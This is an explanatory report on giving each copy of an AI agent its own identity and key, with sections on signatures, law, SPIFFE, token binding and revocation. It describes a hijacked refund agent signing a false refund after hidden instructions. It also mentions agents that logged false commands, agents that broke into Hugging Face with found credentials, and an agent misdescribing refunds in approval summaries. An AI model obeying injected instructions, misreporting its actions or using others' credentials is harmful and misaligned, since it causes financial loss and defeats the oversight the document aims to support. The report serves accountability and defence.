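The toy rule is easy to cheat. Changing the amount to $474 as well restores the second fingerprint to 372 and the third to 710. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same fingerprint.

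Even with SHA-256, someone who controls the whole log can rewrite an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, producing a consistent chain. The company therefore has to give the latest fingerprint to a party outside its control, such as the payments service. If it does this every hour, it can secretly rewrite at most the last hour of entries.

A hash chain also can't show that an entry was true when the program wrote it. Some of OpenAI's agents ran something other than the command on record, and a chain would have preserved the false entry. An action that nobody logged leaves no gap in the chain, so the company would have to compare its log with the payments service's to find a refund missing from its own.

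EU law gives special status to certain records of this kind, called qualified electronic ledgers. Better Regulation's *Requirements for qualified electronic ledgers* (2024) reproduces the conditions. The ledger must establish where each record came from, keep the records in a unique order, and make any later change immediately detectable. An approved outside provider must create and manage it, so a hash chain on the refund company's own server wouldn't qualify.

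### Proving when an agent signed

Revoking a key casts doubt on the signatures already made with it. Suppose a thief copies agent 17's private key at 14:00 and the company revokes it at 15:03. At 16:00 the thief can still sign a request and date it 14:30. The company could also revoke the key and then falsely claim that a thief had backdated a genuine signature.

NIST's control on time stamps relies on the organisation's internal system clocks. The time stamps help an investigator put events in order, but they prove little to someone who suspects the organisation, because it can set its own clocks.

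An independent time-stamping service provides better evidence. When the payments service receives a signed request, it sends a fingerprint of the request and signature to the time-stamping service, which adds the current time and signs the result. This proves that the agent's signature existed by then. A signature stamped at 14:30 must predate the revocation, and the thief can't get a 14:30 stamp at 16:00.

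But the stamp doesn't show who made the signature. The thief had the key for 63 minutes before the company revoked it, and any request the thief signed and sent in that time would get a genuine stamp. The parties need a contract or a legal rule to decide who bears any resulting loss.

### What the law asks for

*Regulation (EU) No 910/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as eIDAS, is the EU's main law on electronic signatures. Article 26, *Requirements for advanced electronic signatures*, sets four conditions a signature must meet to count as advanced rather than ordinary. The signature must be "uniquely linked to the signatory" and capable of identifying them. The signatory must be able, with a high level of confidence, to use the signing key "under his sole control". Any later change to the signed data must be detectable.

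A signatory under eIDAS is a natural person, so an AI agent can't be one even if it has its own key. An employee can be a signatory, but if she gives her signing key to an agent that can sign without her, she has probably lost sole control of the key. She could argue that the agent is merely her tool, but that is much harder to argue if 40 agents have the key and she can't tell which of them used it.

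Companies use electronic seals instead. The creator of a seal is a legal person, such as a company, and the requirements for an advanced seal include the creator's control of the key but not *sole* control. The company could therefore seal requests from all 40 refund agents, and the seal would still identify the company.

Article 35 of Regulation (EU) No 910/2014 gives a qualified seal, the strongest kind, a legal presumption that the data are intact and come from the stated origin. The company would then have to overcome this presumption to deny the request. The law requires a certified device to protect the seal's key, so the company couldn't simply copy the key into 40 settings files, but all the agents could still send requests to that device.

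Under the same article, courts can't reject a seal as evidence solely because it is electronic or not qualified. A non-qualified seal is admissible but doesn't get the presumption.

US law is less specific about technology. Nearly every state has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Section 9, reproduced in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Attribution of electronic signature; effect*, attributes an electronic record to a person, which can be a company, if it "was the act of the person". Anyone can prove this "in any manner", including by showing that a security procedure works.

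The Maine Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transaction Act* defines an electronic signature as one that a person adopts "with the intent to sign the record". The Act largely prevents a company from disowning a refund that an agent requested on its own by arguing that nobody there intended to sign it. It recognises "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each action, and its official comments treat what such a program does as the act of whoever uses it. Two programs can form a contract without any individual knowing about it.

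The company can still say that a thief used its key. Because section 9 lets the parties argue over how well a security procedure works, a careless company's denial may be more believable than a careful one's. Theft is easier to believe if the key sat in a settings file on every machine than if it was kept in a secure chip. A payments service can remove the careless company's advantage with a contract that makes the customer responsible for every use of its key, and section 9 lets courts consider such agreements.

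PocketLaw's *Determining attribution* reproduces a provision from a separate Maryland law on contracts for software and digital information. The provision explicitly attributes an electronic agent's acts to the person who uses it, but puts the burden of proof on whoever relies on the attribution. If neither side can show whether the company's agent or a thief sent the request, the payments service loses under this rule.

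Control AU-10 in NIST's catalogue is the only one of these texts that uses the word nonrepudiation. It requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed certain actions, which each organisation chooses. The previous version, reproduced in Cloudaware's *AU-10 Non-Repudiation*, required protection against someone "falsely denying having performed" an action. The older wording is more realistic. Even a signature from a secure chip isn't irrefutable, since an administrator might have had access to the chip.

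AU-10 clearly covers a refund agent that works for a named employee. Whether it covers an agent that works for the company in general is less clear, because the control requires the process to be acting for an individual. If a company interprets the control strictly, it will also want evidence of which process acted, and a signature from a key with 40 copies can't provide that.

### A hijacked agent with a valid key

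Suppose the company fixes every technical weakness. Agent 17 has its own key in a secure chip, it signs the full request, and an outside service stamps the time. A customer then sends agent 17 a message with hidden instructions, and the agent signs a false refund.

The company can't credibly deny that agent 17's key made the signature, but it can truthfully say that nobody there wanted the refund. The signature doesn't contradict this, because it identifies the key, not the person whose instruction the agent followed. Otsuka and colleagues note that an attacker can manipulate an agent's instructions without changing the model, and that a credential for a running program proves nothing about what the program will do next.

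Proof of possession and hardware don't help here because nobody has stolen anything. A complete record of what the agent read would help the company recover money from the customer, but it might not help against the payments service. Under UETA's official comments, the program is the company's tool, and courts may well decide that the company must bear the cost when someone manipulates it.

To prove what a person wanted, the company needs separate evidence of that person's approval. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) leaves open how to tie an agent's actions back to human authorization. An employee could, for example, sign the amount and destination of each large refund with a key that the agent can't use.

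The identity company iProov has released open-source software based on a similar idea. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports a talk by iProov's chief technology officer, Dominic Forrest. He argues that a password or passkey (a sign-in key stored on a device) alone doesn't show whether a person or an agent gave the approval. iProov wants to add a live check of the person's face, which would make it harder for an agent to approve its own request. However, the company has an obvious interest in recommending face checks.

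If each of the 40 agents asked for approval once every five minutes, employees would receive 480 requests an hour and would soon approve them without reading them. Galluzzo warned of this "consent exhaustion" at the same conference. The company could require approval only for refunds above $400, but an attacker who learned the limit would request $399 refunds.

An approval can be misleading even if the employee reads the summary before approving. If agent 17 writes that summary, it may describe a false refund as a routine one. The approval system should therefore show the amount and bank account directly from the request that the payments service will receive.

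### An operator that issues every key

The refund company would probably run its own issuer for the agents' keys. The issuer certifies that a particular public key belongs to agent 17, but it could also generate another key pair, certify it as agent 17's, and use it to sign any message. A dishonest issuer could therefore publish a key under any name, as an agent could on the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised.

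It hardly matters to the payments service whether agent 17 signed the refund or an administrator signed in its name, because either way the signature came from inside the company. The signature is therefore stronger evidence against the company than against the instance.

The company's ability to sign as one of its agents matters when it wants to blame someone else. Suppose an outside developer built agent 17 and promised to pay for its mistakes. If one of the company's own agents makes a costly error, the company has a reason to forge agent 17's signature, and the developer can't easily prove the forgery. The same problem arises inside the company if one team runs the issuer and another has to answer for the agent.

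If an agent generates its private key inside a chip, the issuer can't copy that key, but it can still certify a second key in the agent's name. An outside issuer would be more convincing than the company itself. The company could also publish every certificate in a log that it can't change without being detected, as the authorities that certify websites already do. The developer could then search the log for a second certificate in agent 17's name, though someone would have to check regularly.

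### Making the key holder liable

The law could hold someone responsible for whatever a key signs, without requiring proof of which agent acted. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes doing this through an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. Like an ordinary company, an A-corp could own property, make contracts and go to court.

One or more of the AIs that run the A-corp would receive an owner key that lets them take any action the law allows. They could also issue limited tokens to other AIs, such as one that permits purchases of up to $100. A public registry would list the A-corp's owners and public keys, so a bank could check a signature within milliseconds and investigators could trace a token back to the owner key.

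Anything signed with a valid key or token would legally be the A-corp's act. The A-corp couldn't argue in its defence that one of its AIs had exceeded its orders, because that AI wouldn't be a separate legal party. Arbel and colleagues want to base responsibility on "key possession and delegation", without deciding whether 17 copies of a model are one agent or 17.

If the 40 refund agents belonged to an A-corp, the payments service would need only a valid signature. The company's denial would be legally irrelevant even if a customer had hijacked agent 17 or someone had signed in its name, so nobody would have to disprove it. The company would still need separate tokens to find and stop the right agent.

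Stolen keys are a serious problem for the proposal. If anyone holding the key can act for the A-corp, a thief can bind it to a contract or empty its account. This result is defensible because the A-corp is best placed to protect its key and would have a strong reason to do so. But US law generally limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised use of a stolen credit card to $50.

Arbel and colleagues answer three objections, none of which is about key theft: that they treat AIs too much like people, that an AI might behave well only until it is powerful enough not to, and that A-corps could leave AIs in control of much of the economy.

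The A-corp might also be unable to pay its victims. An A-corp with $1,000 could sign for an action that causes a $50,000 loss. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which the owners normally risk only what they have invested. They reply that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital for its business, and they would accept stricter liability if experience showed a need for it.

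The proposal helps least when an agent causes harm without signing anything. Arbel and colleagues recognise that agents may lie about their identity and that accident victims can't check a credential beforehand. They would therefore require agents to register for economically significant actions and businesses to check their credentials, with severe penalties for those that don't. This could work for payments and contracts. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face used other people's credentials they had found on the internet, and Hugging Face couldn't have used a registry of A-corps to find out whose agents they were.

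## Per-instance identity: what it is and how it is issued

If each refund agent had its own key, the payments service's log could identify the agent behind the $480 refund. Per-instance identity means an identifier and a credential that belong to only one agent instance. The identifier names the instance in logs and access rules, and the credential lets the instance prove that the name is its own. The company needs both, because an agent can give a false name, and separate keys don't help if the log records every agent as "refund-agent".

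### Identities for configurations, sessions and tasks

An operator can also give an identity to a configuration, a user's session or a single task.

| The identity belongs to | When it ends | Who could have sent a request under it |
|---|---|---|
| A configuration, such as version 12 of the refund agent | When the company retires the version | Any of the 40 agents |
| An employee's session | When she signs out | Any agent that worked for her in that session |
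| A task, such as one customer's complaint | When the agents finish the task | Any agent that worked on it |
| An instance | When the running copy stops | That agent |

A task identity records the purpose of a request best, but the company would need 11,520 of them a day if each of the 40 agents called the payments service every five minutes, each time for a different customer.

Task identities can also mislead an investigator. Suppose agent 17 reads a hidden instruction at 13:40 while handling one customer's complaint, keeps it in its working memory, and obeys it at 14:03 while handling another's. The task identity on the false refund leads to the second customer, who did nothing wrong, while the instance identity leads to agent 17, whose history includes both complaints. If the company starts a new instance for each complaint and deletes it afterwards, the two identities coincide and this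 problem does not arise.

An agent that works for an employee needs its own identity as well as the employee's. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, distinguishes a job for the business from a task for one person. An agent that sorts support tickets does a job for the business, so it runs under its own identity alone. An agent that changes servers for an engineer sends its own identity and the engineer's with each request, and may do only what both are allowed to do. Thakker doesn't discuss copies of the same agent, so an operator could follow his advice and still run 40 ticket-sorting agents under one identity.

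### When an operator copies, moves or changes an agent

An operator can copy an AI agent while it is working, which is impossible with a human employee. John Fiske, who chairs a risk group at the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry association, originally planned to extend the group's framework for human identity to agents. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, the group wrote a separate framework instead, partly because agents can exist for seconds or indefinitely and operators can copy them at scale.

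Two rules settle most of the difficult cases. A copy of an instance should never inherit a key, and the issuer should recheck an instance when something it checked earlier has changed.

| What the operator does | Is it the same instance? | What should happen to the key |
|---|---|---|
| Forks a running agent into two | The original is, the copy isn't | The copy gets a new key |
| Restores an agent from a snapshot | No | The issuer refuses the saved key and issues a new one |
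| Moves an agent to another machine | No | The old key stays behind and the operator revokes it |
| Gives a running agent a new model | Yes, with a new configuration | The agent can keep it once the issuer has checked the change |
| Lets an agent start sub-agents | Each sub-agent is a new instance | Each gets its own key, with narrower permissions |

When an ordinary program forks, the operating system duplicates its memory, including any private key in it, so both copies can sign with that key. Forking an AI agent often means copying only the conversation so far into a new process, which has no key unless the conversation contains one. If the agent has displayed a token, as some did in Okta's tests, every later fork has the token too. The company should record which instance each fork came from, since a hidden instruction in the conversation they share affects both.

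A snapshot is a saved copy of a program's memory or of a whole machine. Short credential lifetimes help here, because a certificate in yesterday's snapshot has probably expired. But if the company restores a fresh snapshot twice, two agents have the same valid key, and their signatures may give the key away. Common schemes such as ECDSA need a new secret number *k* for each signature, and two copies of one snapshot may generate the same *k*. In ordinary arithmetic, which leaves out a step that real signatures use, a signature is

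*s = (h + rd) / k*

where *h* is a fingerprint of the message, *d* is the private key and *r* is a public number that depends on *k*. Suppose *d* = 7, *k* = 3 and *r* = 5. One copy signs a message with *h* = 10 and gets (10 + 35) / 3 = 15. The other signs a message with *h* = 40 and gets (40 + 35) / 3 = 25. Anyone who sees both signatures can calculate *k* = (40 − 10) / (25 − 15) = 3, and then *d* = (15 × 3 − 10) / 5 = 7. Many programs now avoid this by calculating *k* from the key and the message.

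When an agent moves to another machine, the issuer's evidence about its machine goes out of date. The *Agent Authenticator* proposal gives the agent a new credential when its session moves from a laptop to the cloud, and the laptop's key stays on the laptop. A session number in both logs can connect the work before and after the move.

A change of model is harder to detect. Many agents send text to a model that another company hosts, so the operator can switch models by changing one line of a settings file, while the process, machine and key stay the same. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes tying each agent's identity to a signature of its current code and model and checking it at every critical operation. That works if the operator has the model's files, but with a hosted model the operator has to rely on the provider to announce changes.

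Sub-agents are hard to identify individually when they aren't separate programs. Some software runs a "researcher" and a "reviewer" as two sets of instructions inside one process, so an issuer that checks processes identifies them as a single caller. Yet each may read different documents, and an attacker could mislead one and not the other. To distinguish them, the operator has to run them in separate processes or issue each its own token.

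### How SPIFFE issues an identity

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for identifying running software, and SPIRE is a program that implements it. Booth and colleagues list both among the standards that NIST is considering for agents. A SPIRE server acts as the issuer, and a helper program runs on each machine. (SPIRE's documentation calls the helper an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.)

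An administrator first writes a rule, for example that any program running under the refund service account on this machine gets a certain name. The rest is automatic:

1. The helper starts and proves which machine it is on. In Amazon's cloud, it can show the server a description of the machine that Amazon has signed.
2. The server checks the proof, gives the helper a certificate of its own and sends it the rules for that machine.
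3. A refund agent starts and contacts the helper through a local channel. It doesn't present a password, so the company has no initial secret to store in a settings file.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, and asks the container platform which service account that process runs under.
5. If the answers match a rule, the helper gives the agent a private key and a certificate with its name, signed by the server.
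6. The agent presents the certificate to a service, which verifies the signature and logs the name.

Attestation, the checking of evidence about what code is running and where, happens first for the machine and then for the process. The certificate lasts an hour by default, and the helper renews it about halfway through. The agent can also request a signed token, which lasts five minutes by default.

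An outside payments service probably won't accept certificates from the refund company's private issuer, so the agents would present them to the company's own gateway or authorization server, which would deal with the payments service.

SPIFFE also doesn't check which model an agent uses. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that SPIFFE identifies the machine or container, and that the model's weights could be anything. If someone replaced a refund agent's model, the agent would normally keep receiving certificates under the same name.

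### Forty copies with one name

Whether workload identity, the kind that SPIFFE provides, distinguishes copies of one agent depends on the administrator's rules. SPIFFE's documentation defines a workload as software deployed for a single purpose, and allows one workload to consist of many running instances. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity distinguishes thousands of copies without a separate enrolment for each, but the usual rules don't distinguish copies.

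Many companies run containers with Kubernetes, software that starts copies and spreads them across machines. SPIRE's introductory tutorial for Kubernetes builds a program's name from its namespace (a section of the system, often one team's) and its service account. Under that pattern, a refund agent's name would be

`spiffe://refunds.example/ns/payments/sa/refund-agent`

All 40 copies have the same namespace and service account, so they all get this name. Istio, a widely used networking layer for Kubernetes, names programs the same way. A company could therefore replace its shared API key with short-lived certificates and still have logs that don't show which agent acted.

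The copies may even share private keys. If a rule matches on the namespace and service account, the helper keeps one certificate and key for that rule and gives them to every matching process on its machine. If four machines each run ten agents, the 40 agents share four keys. Logging the certificate's serial number would narrow the candidates to ten agents, which is no better than logging the source address.

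SPIRE also has an add-on that automatically writes a rule for each pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs a copy, so each copy has a different key. But the add-on's usual template uses the same naming pattern, so all the copies still share a name. A service could tell them apart only by logging serial numbers or key fingerprints, and the company would need a record of which pod received which.

Administrators have a good reason for using one name. The company wants one access rule that lets every refund agent make refunds, and it doesn't want to edit that rule whenever a copy starts. A longer name can serve both purposes:

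`spiffe://refunds.example/refund-agent/v12/instance/4c1e`

The access rule can match the part of the name before "instance", while the log records the full name. Some services compare only complete names and would need changes. The last part of the name should be a random identifier that Kubernetes never reuses. A name such as refund-agent-17 is less suitable, because Kubernetes can give it to a replacement after the first agent has stopped.

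### Binding a token to its holder

A refund agent can use its own certificate to get an OAuth access token. The issuer can bind the token to that agent's certificate or key to stop another agent from using a copy.

In TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, normally only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, the caller also sends its certificate and signs part of the opening exchange to prove that it has the matching private key. The token issuer puts a fingerprint of the certificate in the access token, and the relying service compares it with the certificate on the connection. Someone who steals only the token can't open a matching connection.

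Mutual TLS is awkward when connections end before they reach the service. Large services often receive traffic at a load balancer, which decrypts it and spreads it across several machines. The load balancer must pass on the client's certificate details, and the service must accept those details from no other source.

Certificate renewal can also force an agent to replace an access token before it expires. Suppose an agent gets a one-hour token at 14:00, bound to its current certificate, and SPIRE replaces the certificate at 14:30. The token doesn't match the new certificate, so the agent has to get another token half an hour early.

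DPoP avoids both problems. The agent can keep one key for as long as it runs, and load balancers can pass on its signed proofs unchanged. Each proof contains a fingerprint of the access token and a unique number, and a service that stores recent numbers can reject a proof that someone has copied and resent. With either method, each agent needs its own key.

### Naming the agent and the principal

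When a refund agent works for an employee, the token should identify both. OAuth token exchange, which the IETF standardised in 2020, makes this possible. The agent sends the authorization server two tokens: a subject token, which represents the employee, and an actor token, which represents the agent. The server checks that this agent may act for this employee and issues a new token with contents such as these:

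`sub=dana  act.sub=refund-agent/v12/instance/4c1e  key=9f:27:…  expires=14:15`

Here "sub" is the subject, Dana, and "act" is the actor claim. The payments gateway can log both names and check that the request came with a proof made with the right key. The log can identify a particular copy of the agent only if the actor claim names that copy. If the server writes "refund-agent" there, all 40 copies produce the same entry.

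The actor token is optional. Without it, the server can issue a token that names only Dana, and the agent's actions will look like hers. A company that wants to know which agent acted must configure its server to refuse requests without an actor token.

If the agent passes part of the job to a sub-agent, a second exchange can nest one actor claim inside another, with the outer claim naming the sub-agent and the inner one naming the agent that started it. Under the standard, services are to base access decisions on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. A log can show the whole chain, but the claim alone doesn't ensure that the sub-agent has fewer permissions than its parent. Otsuka and colleagues consider the central gap in accountability to be the lack of a deployed standard for verifying such chains.

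### Whether uniqueness needs hardware

A company that runs its own agents can make each instance unique without relying on hardware, so the claim by Otsuka and colleagues that only hardware can do this is too strong for such a company. Copying an agent's weights creates another agent but doesn't copy the first one's key. The company's issuer can refuse to give out the same key twice, so the second agent will have a different identity or none.

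The claim is right about anyone who can copy the key itself. SPIRE gives the private key to the agent's process, so an attacker or administrator who can read that process's memory can copy it. Software can make copying harder, but a security chip prevents it.

Hardware doesn't guarantee a separate identity for each agent either, since one chip can sign for every agent on its machine. Confidential computing, in which a processor isolates a program's memory even from the machine's administrator, has a similar weakness. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program, and a key service releases a key if the fingerprint matches the expected one. Two copies of the same program have the same fingerprint, so a key service that checks nothing else will give both the same key. To avoid this, each copy can generate its own key inside the isolated memory.

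Virtual security chips are less reliable because they are software. An administrator who clones a virtual machine in VMware's vSphere can choose to copy the virtual chip's secrets to the clone.

A chip can keep a key on one machine, but even a perfect chip can't ensure that only one copy of an agent exists, because someone can run the same model on another machine under another key.

Ramil and colleagues propose replacing the central issuer with decentralised identifiers, which each agent derives from its own public key. They argue that a central registrar suits agents poorly when operators fork them across platforms that don't trust each other. The refund company doesn't have this problem because it can act as registrar for all its agents. Strangers can use a decentralised identifier to check that the same key signed two messages, but anyone can easily create thousands of identifiers. Ramil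 and colleagues would also check fingerprints of the agent's model and behaviour. These could reveal that a model had been replaced, but 40 copies of one refund agent would have the same model fingerprint and probably behave much alike.

### Keys that the agent never holds

The *Agent Authenticator* proposal, by the independent researcher Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, adapts passkeys to agents. A program called the authenticator keeps its keys in the machine's security chip and signs for the agent, which never receives the keys. The software that launched the agent tells the authenticator which service the connection leads to. If a hidden instruction sends the agent to an attacker's website, the authenticator has no key for that site and won't sign.

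To register an agent with a service:

1. The authenticator creates a key for that agent and that service only.
2. An employee reads a plain-language description of what the agent may do, until when, and which actions need fresh approval. She signs this "mandate" with her own passkey.
3. The service checks the mandate and the evidence about the hardware, then stores the public key as a credential that it can revoke separately.

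The agent can then authenticate without her. The authenticator checks each request against the mandate and signs it, and the service issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key with DPoP. A sub-agent needs its own attested key and a child mandate, which can't permit more services or actions than the parent mandate or last longer than it does.

Forty refund agents that each use three services would have 120 keys if each agent had a separate key for each service. Each mandate names one key, so an employee would have to sign 120 mandates unless the company used child mandates for most of them. Separate keys are manageable for a developer with two coding agents but not for a company whose fleet starts new copies every few minutes.

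The authenticator also includes a counter in what it signs, and the service checks that the number rises each time. Suppose someone clones the key when the counter is at 100, and the real agent then signs in with 101 and 102. If the clone uses 101, the service revokes the credential because the number hasn't increased. If the attacker instead jumps ahead to 500, the real agent's 103 triggers the revocation. The service can detect that two parties have the key, but it can't identify the genuine one. It can't detect the clone if the real agent has already stopped, and it may wrongly revoke the key if two honest requests arrive in the wrong order.

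Services can require different levels of key protection. At the lowest level, the key is held in software, and at the highest, it is held in hardware that also isolates the agent's code. A laptop typically reaches the second-highest level, at which the chip protects the key but can't identify which process is requesting its use. The authenticator therefore signs only for processes it launched. This check is ordinary software, and Ganesan acknowledges that an attacker with administrator rights can defeat it.

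The keys also don't match instances exactly. The paper treats a running process and everything it starts as one agent, so sub-agents without child mandates share a key. On a laptop, a key lasts until its mandate expires or someone revokes it, which may be long after the process has stopped. In the cloud, a key lasts for one task.

Ganesan hasn't built the full system or measured its speed or security, but he estimates how it would have performed in five real incidents. In one, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' computers. He judges that the design would have blocked this because the computers would have had no credentials on disk. That seems right for services that accept the new keys. For other services, the authenticator may still have to get ordinary tokens through an intermediary, though it wouldn't show them to the model.

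### Group signatures

The refund company may want to identify its own agents without letting the payments service track each one. Group signatures, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, allow this:

1. The company publishes one public key for the whole group and gives each agent a different private key.
2. To sign a request, an agent encrypts its own identity so that only a designated "opener" can read it. It adds a mathematical proof that it belongs to the group and that the encrypted identity is really its own.
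3. The payments service checks the proof with the group's public key. It learns that one of the company's agents signed, but not which.
4. If a refund turns out to be false, the opener decrypts the identity and finds agent 17.

With group signatures, the company can remove a single agent, which it can't do when 40 agents share a copied private key. In a 2004 design by Dan Boneh and Hovav Shacham, the company gives the service a short code for each removed agent, and the service tests every signature against every code. The test takes longer as the list grows. If each agent ran for only five minutes and the company listed it when it stopped, the list would grow by thousands of codes a day. The company would do better to list only compromised agents and replace the group's keys regularly.

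The signatures can be small, and Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Shacham described one in 2004 that takes up less than 200 bytes. The main disadvantage is that the service can't tell whether two requests came from the same agent. If agent 17 makes 30 suspicious refunds, the service can tell only that they came from the group, and it can't limit how many refunds each agent makes. The service also depends on the opener to identify the agent, and if the company is the opener, it could delay or refuse.

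Ordinary certificates with random serial numbers are a simpler compromise. The service can see that 30 refunds came from one agent and block that certificate, while only the company knows which agent it belongs to. This is probably enough for most companies. Group signatures are worth the extra complexity only if the service mustn't learn how many agents there are or follow what each one does.

A related technique, Direct Anonymous Attestation, is part of the standard for security chips. It proves that a signature came from a genuine chip without revealing which one. Nobody can find out later either, so it doesn't help with attribution. None of the ten standards and guidance documents that Otsuka and colleagues evaluate for agents is a group signature scheme.

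### Products, standards and drafts

SPIFFE and SPIRE are in production use. Otsuka and colleagues rate them, together with related IETF work, as the most mature option for authentication. HashiCorp has built SPIFFE into Vault, its product for storing secrets.

Several companies sell or use identities made for agents. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes some of them. Google Cloud gives each agent on its Vertex AI platform an identity and binds the credentials to the environment where the agent runs, so a stolen credential doesn't work elsewhere. "Each agent" may well mean each deployed configuration, which can have several copies.

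OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests, and Cloudflare verifies such signatures for the websites it serves. A website can then reject an impostor that claims to be ChatGPT. But the signature, as described, doesn't show which of the agent's many running copies sent the request or for which user.

The IETF has finished the general-purpose standards but not the ones written for agents. Its drafts are works in progress that anyone can submit. A working group can adopt a draft as a basis for its own work, which doesn't mean that the IETF has approved it. The references in *Agent Authenticator* give the position in November 2026:

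| Document | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Names a subject and an actor in one token | Standard since 2020 |
| DPoP | Binds a token to the holder's key | Standard since 2023 |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Lets a company's sign-in system decide which applications an agent may reach | Working group draft |
| AI Identity Management System (AIMS) | Combines workload identity, OAuth and Shared Signals for agents | Working group draft |
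| AAuth | Gives each agent a signing key and signs every request | Individual draft |
| Prove-Transform-Verify | Ties an agent's identity to hardware evidence about its model and policy | Individual draft |
| Condition-bounded credentials | Lets a chip's key work only while a verified user is present | Individual draft |

In April, Otsuka and colleagues described AIMS as an individual submission with unfinished security sections, and by November a working group had adopted it. Although the standards aren't final, Ganesan reports that some companies' sign-in systems already use the Identity Assertion grant for agents, and the Model Context Protocol uses it too.

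Most published agent tools haven't adopted even older standards such as OAuth. Only 8.5% of the Model Context Protocol servers that Astrix examined used it, though servers that companies run internally may use it more often.

### What official bodies ask for

NIST began its project on agent identity with a concept paper in February 2026. In it, Booth and colleagues ask whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether agents' identities should depend on particular hardware, software or organisations. They also ask how operators should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The paper drew about 650 emailed responses. According to Biometric Update, Galluzzo said at a conference that respondents disagreed over whether to extend or replace existing standards, and that more favoured extending them.

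By August NIST had called for agents to have their own unique identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. In their post for NIST, Fisher and Galluzzo add that operators often deploy short-lived agents without realising that the credentials should be short-lived too. Companies can begin with SPIFFE and OAuth, but consumer agents are harder because a business has little control over the agents its customers use. The FIDO Alliance, which develops passkey standards, is in the early stages of developing credentials that link a consumer's agent to the consumer.

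The project's ten design tenets followed on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which Booth (2026) wrote with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Every agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the agent shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. Operators should keep the decision about what an agent may do separate from the agent's own choices, and involve a person when the stakes are high.

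NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans to test example systems in its laboratory and publish a practice guide with build instructions. Much depends on how NIST defines "every agent" in that guide. A company that uses one SPIFFE name for 40 copies of its refund agent could claim to have given the agent a distinct and traceable identity, and the summary of the tenets doesn't clearly rule out that claim.

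"Traceable identity" is also one of ten principles for managing agents in the Singapore Consensus. Bengio and colleagues ask for unique, verifiable identifiers and for credentials that are limited in scope and time and "non-transferable by the agent". An API key in a settings file fails the last condition, and so does a SPIRE private key if the agent can read its own process's memory or files. A gateway that adds the credential after the request leaves the agent would meet it, as would a key stored in a chip.

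The Consensus divides the work among several parties. Model developers should announce significant changes to a model, which should prompt operators to attest the agent again. Cloud platforms should bind credentials to the environment where the agent runs. When an agent keeps running after the user session that authorised it, the organisation needs a policy on whether the agent's credentials expire, transfer or need new approval. Like NIST, Bengio and colleagues are less definite about copies. They want to trace actions to "the relevant agent or deployment", and a deployment can include all 40 refund agents.

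China's planned standards are more explicit. According to Bengio and colleagues, the country's information technology standards committee is developing separate identifiers for agent packages and agent instances, along with common rules for registration and issuing credentials. All copies of the refund agent would share a package identifier, but each copy would have its own instance identifier.

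## Targeted revocation: what separate identities change and what they do not

If each of the 40 refund agents has its own key and the company traces suspicious activity to agent 17 in the payments service's log, it can revoke that agent's key alone. This is targeted revocation, which stops one agent instance and leaves the others working. A false alarm then stops one agent rather than all 40, so the company can act on weaker suspicion.

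### The new threshold

With a shared key, revoking at once was cheaper only if the alarm was more than one-third likely to be true, because 40 idle agents cost $6,000 over three hours. With separate keys only one agent is idle, so the outage falls from *NhR* to *hR*, or 50 × 3 = $150. Six hours of misuse during a check still cost *LT* = $12,000. Revoking at once is now cheaper when

*p > hR / (hR + LT) = 150 / 12,150 = 1/81*

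or about 1.2%. To see why, suppose the company gets 81 alarms and only one is true. Revoking a key at every alarm costs 81 × 150 = $12,150. Checking every alarm first costs $12,000 in misuse and $150 in outage for the true one, which comes to the same amount.

| Change to the invented inputs | Threshold with one shared key | Threshold with separate keys |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 33% | 1.2% |
| 400 agents | 83% | 1.2% |
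| The check takes one hour | 75% | 7% |
| The compromise costs $20,000 an hour | 5% | 0.1% |
| A lower refund limit cuts the loss to $500 an hour | 67% | 4.8% |

When each agent has its own key, revoking a key stops only one agent, however many the company runs, so large fleets gain the most. The company can also use a rule that revokes keys automatically even if most of the revocations are false alarms. That would have been reckless with a shared key, because each false alarm would have stopped the whole fleet.

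The calculation assumes that the company knows which agent is compromised, that the relying service checks each agent's identity and refuses the revoked one, and that the other 39 agents are sound. It also assumes that a revoked agent can do no further harm.

### When the alarm points to the wrong agent

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested automatic revocation in a small laboratory, using a mock records service. The service contained a decoy key that, in theory, only an attacker would use. If a client used the decoy, a gateway blocked that client for 15 minutes.

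In a run on Google Cloud, a decoy server raised the alarm instead. The attacker logged in to the decoy, and within 303 milliseconds the gateway refused its request, even though it had a valid token. Another client completed all 100 of its requests. This is a single measurement (an earlier version of the gateway took 266 milliseconds), but it suggests how fast revocation can be when nobody has to make a decision first.

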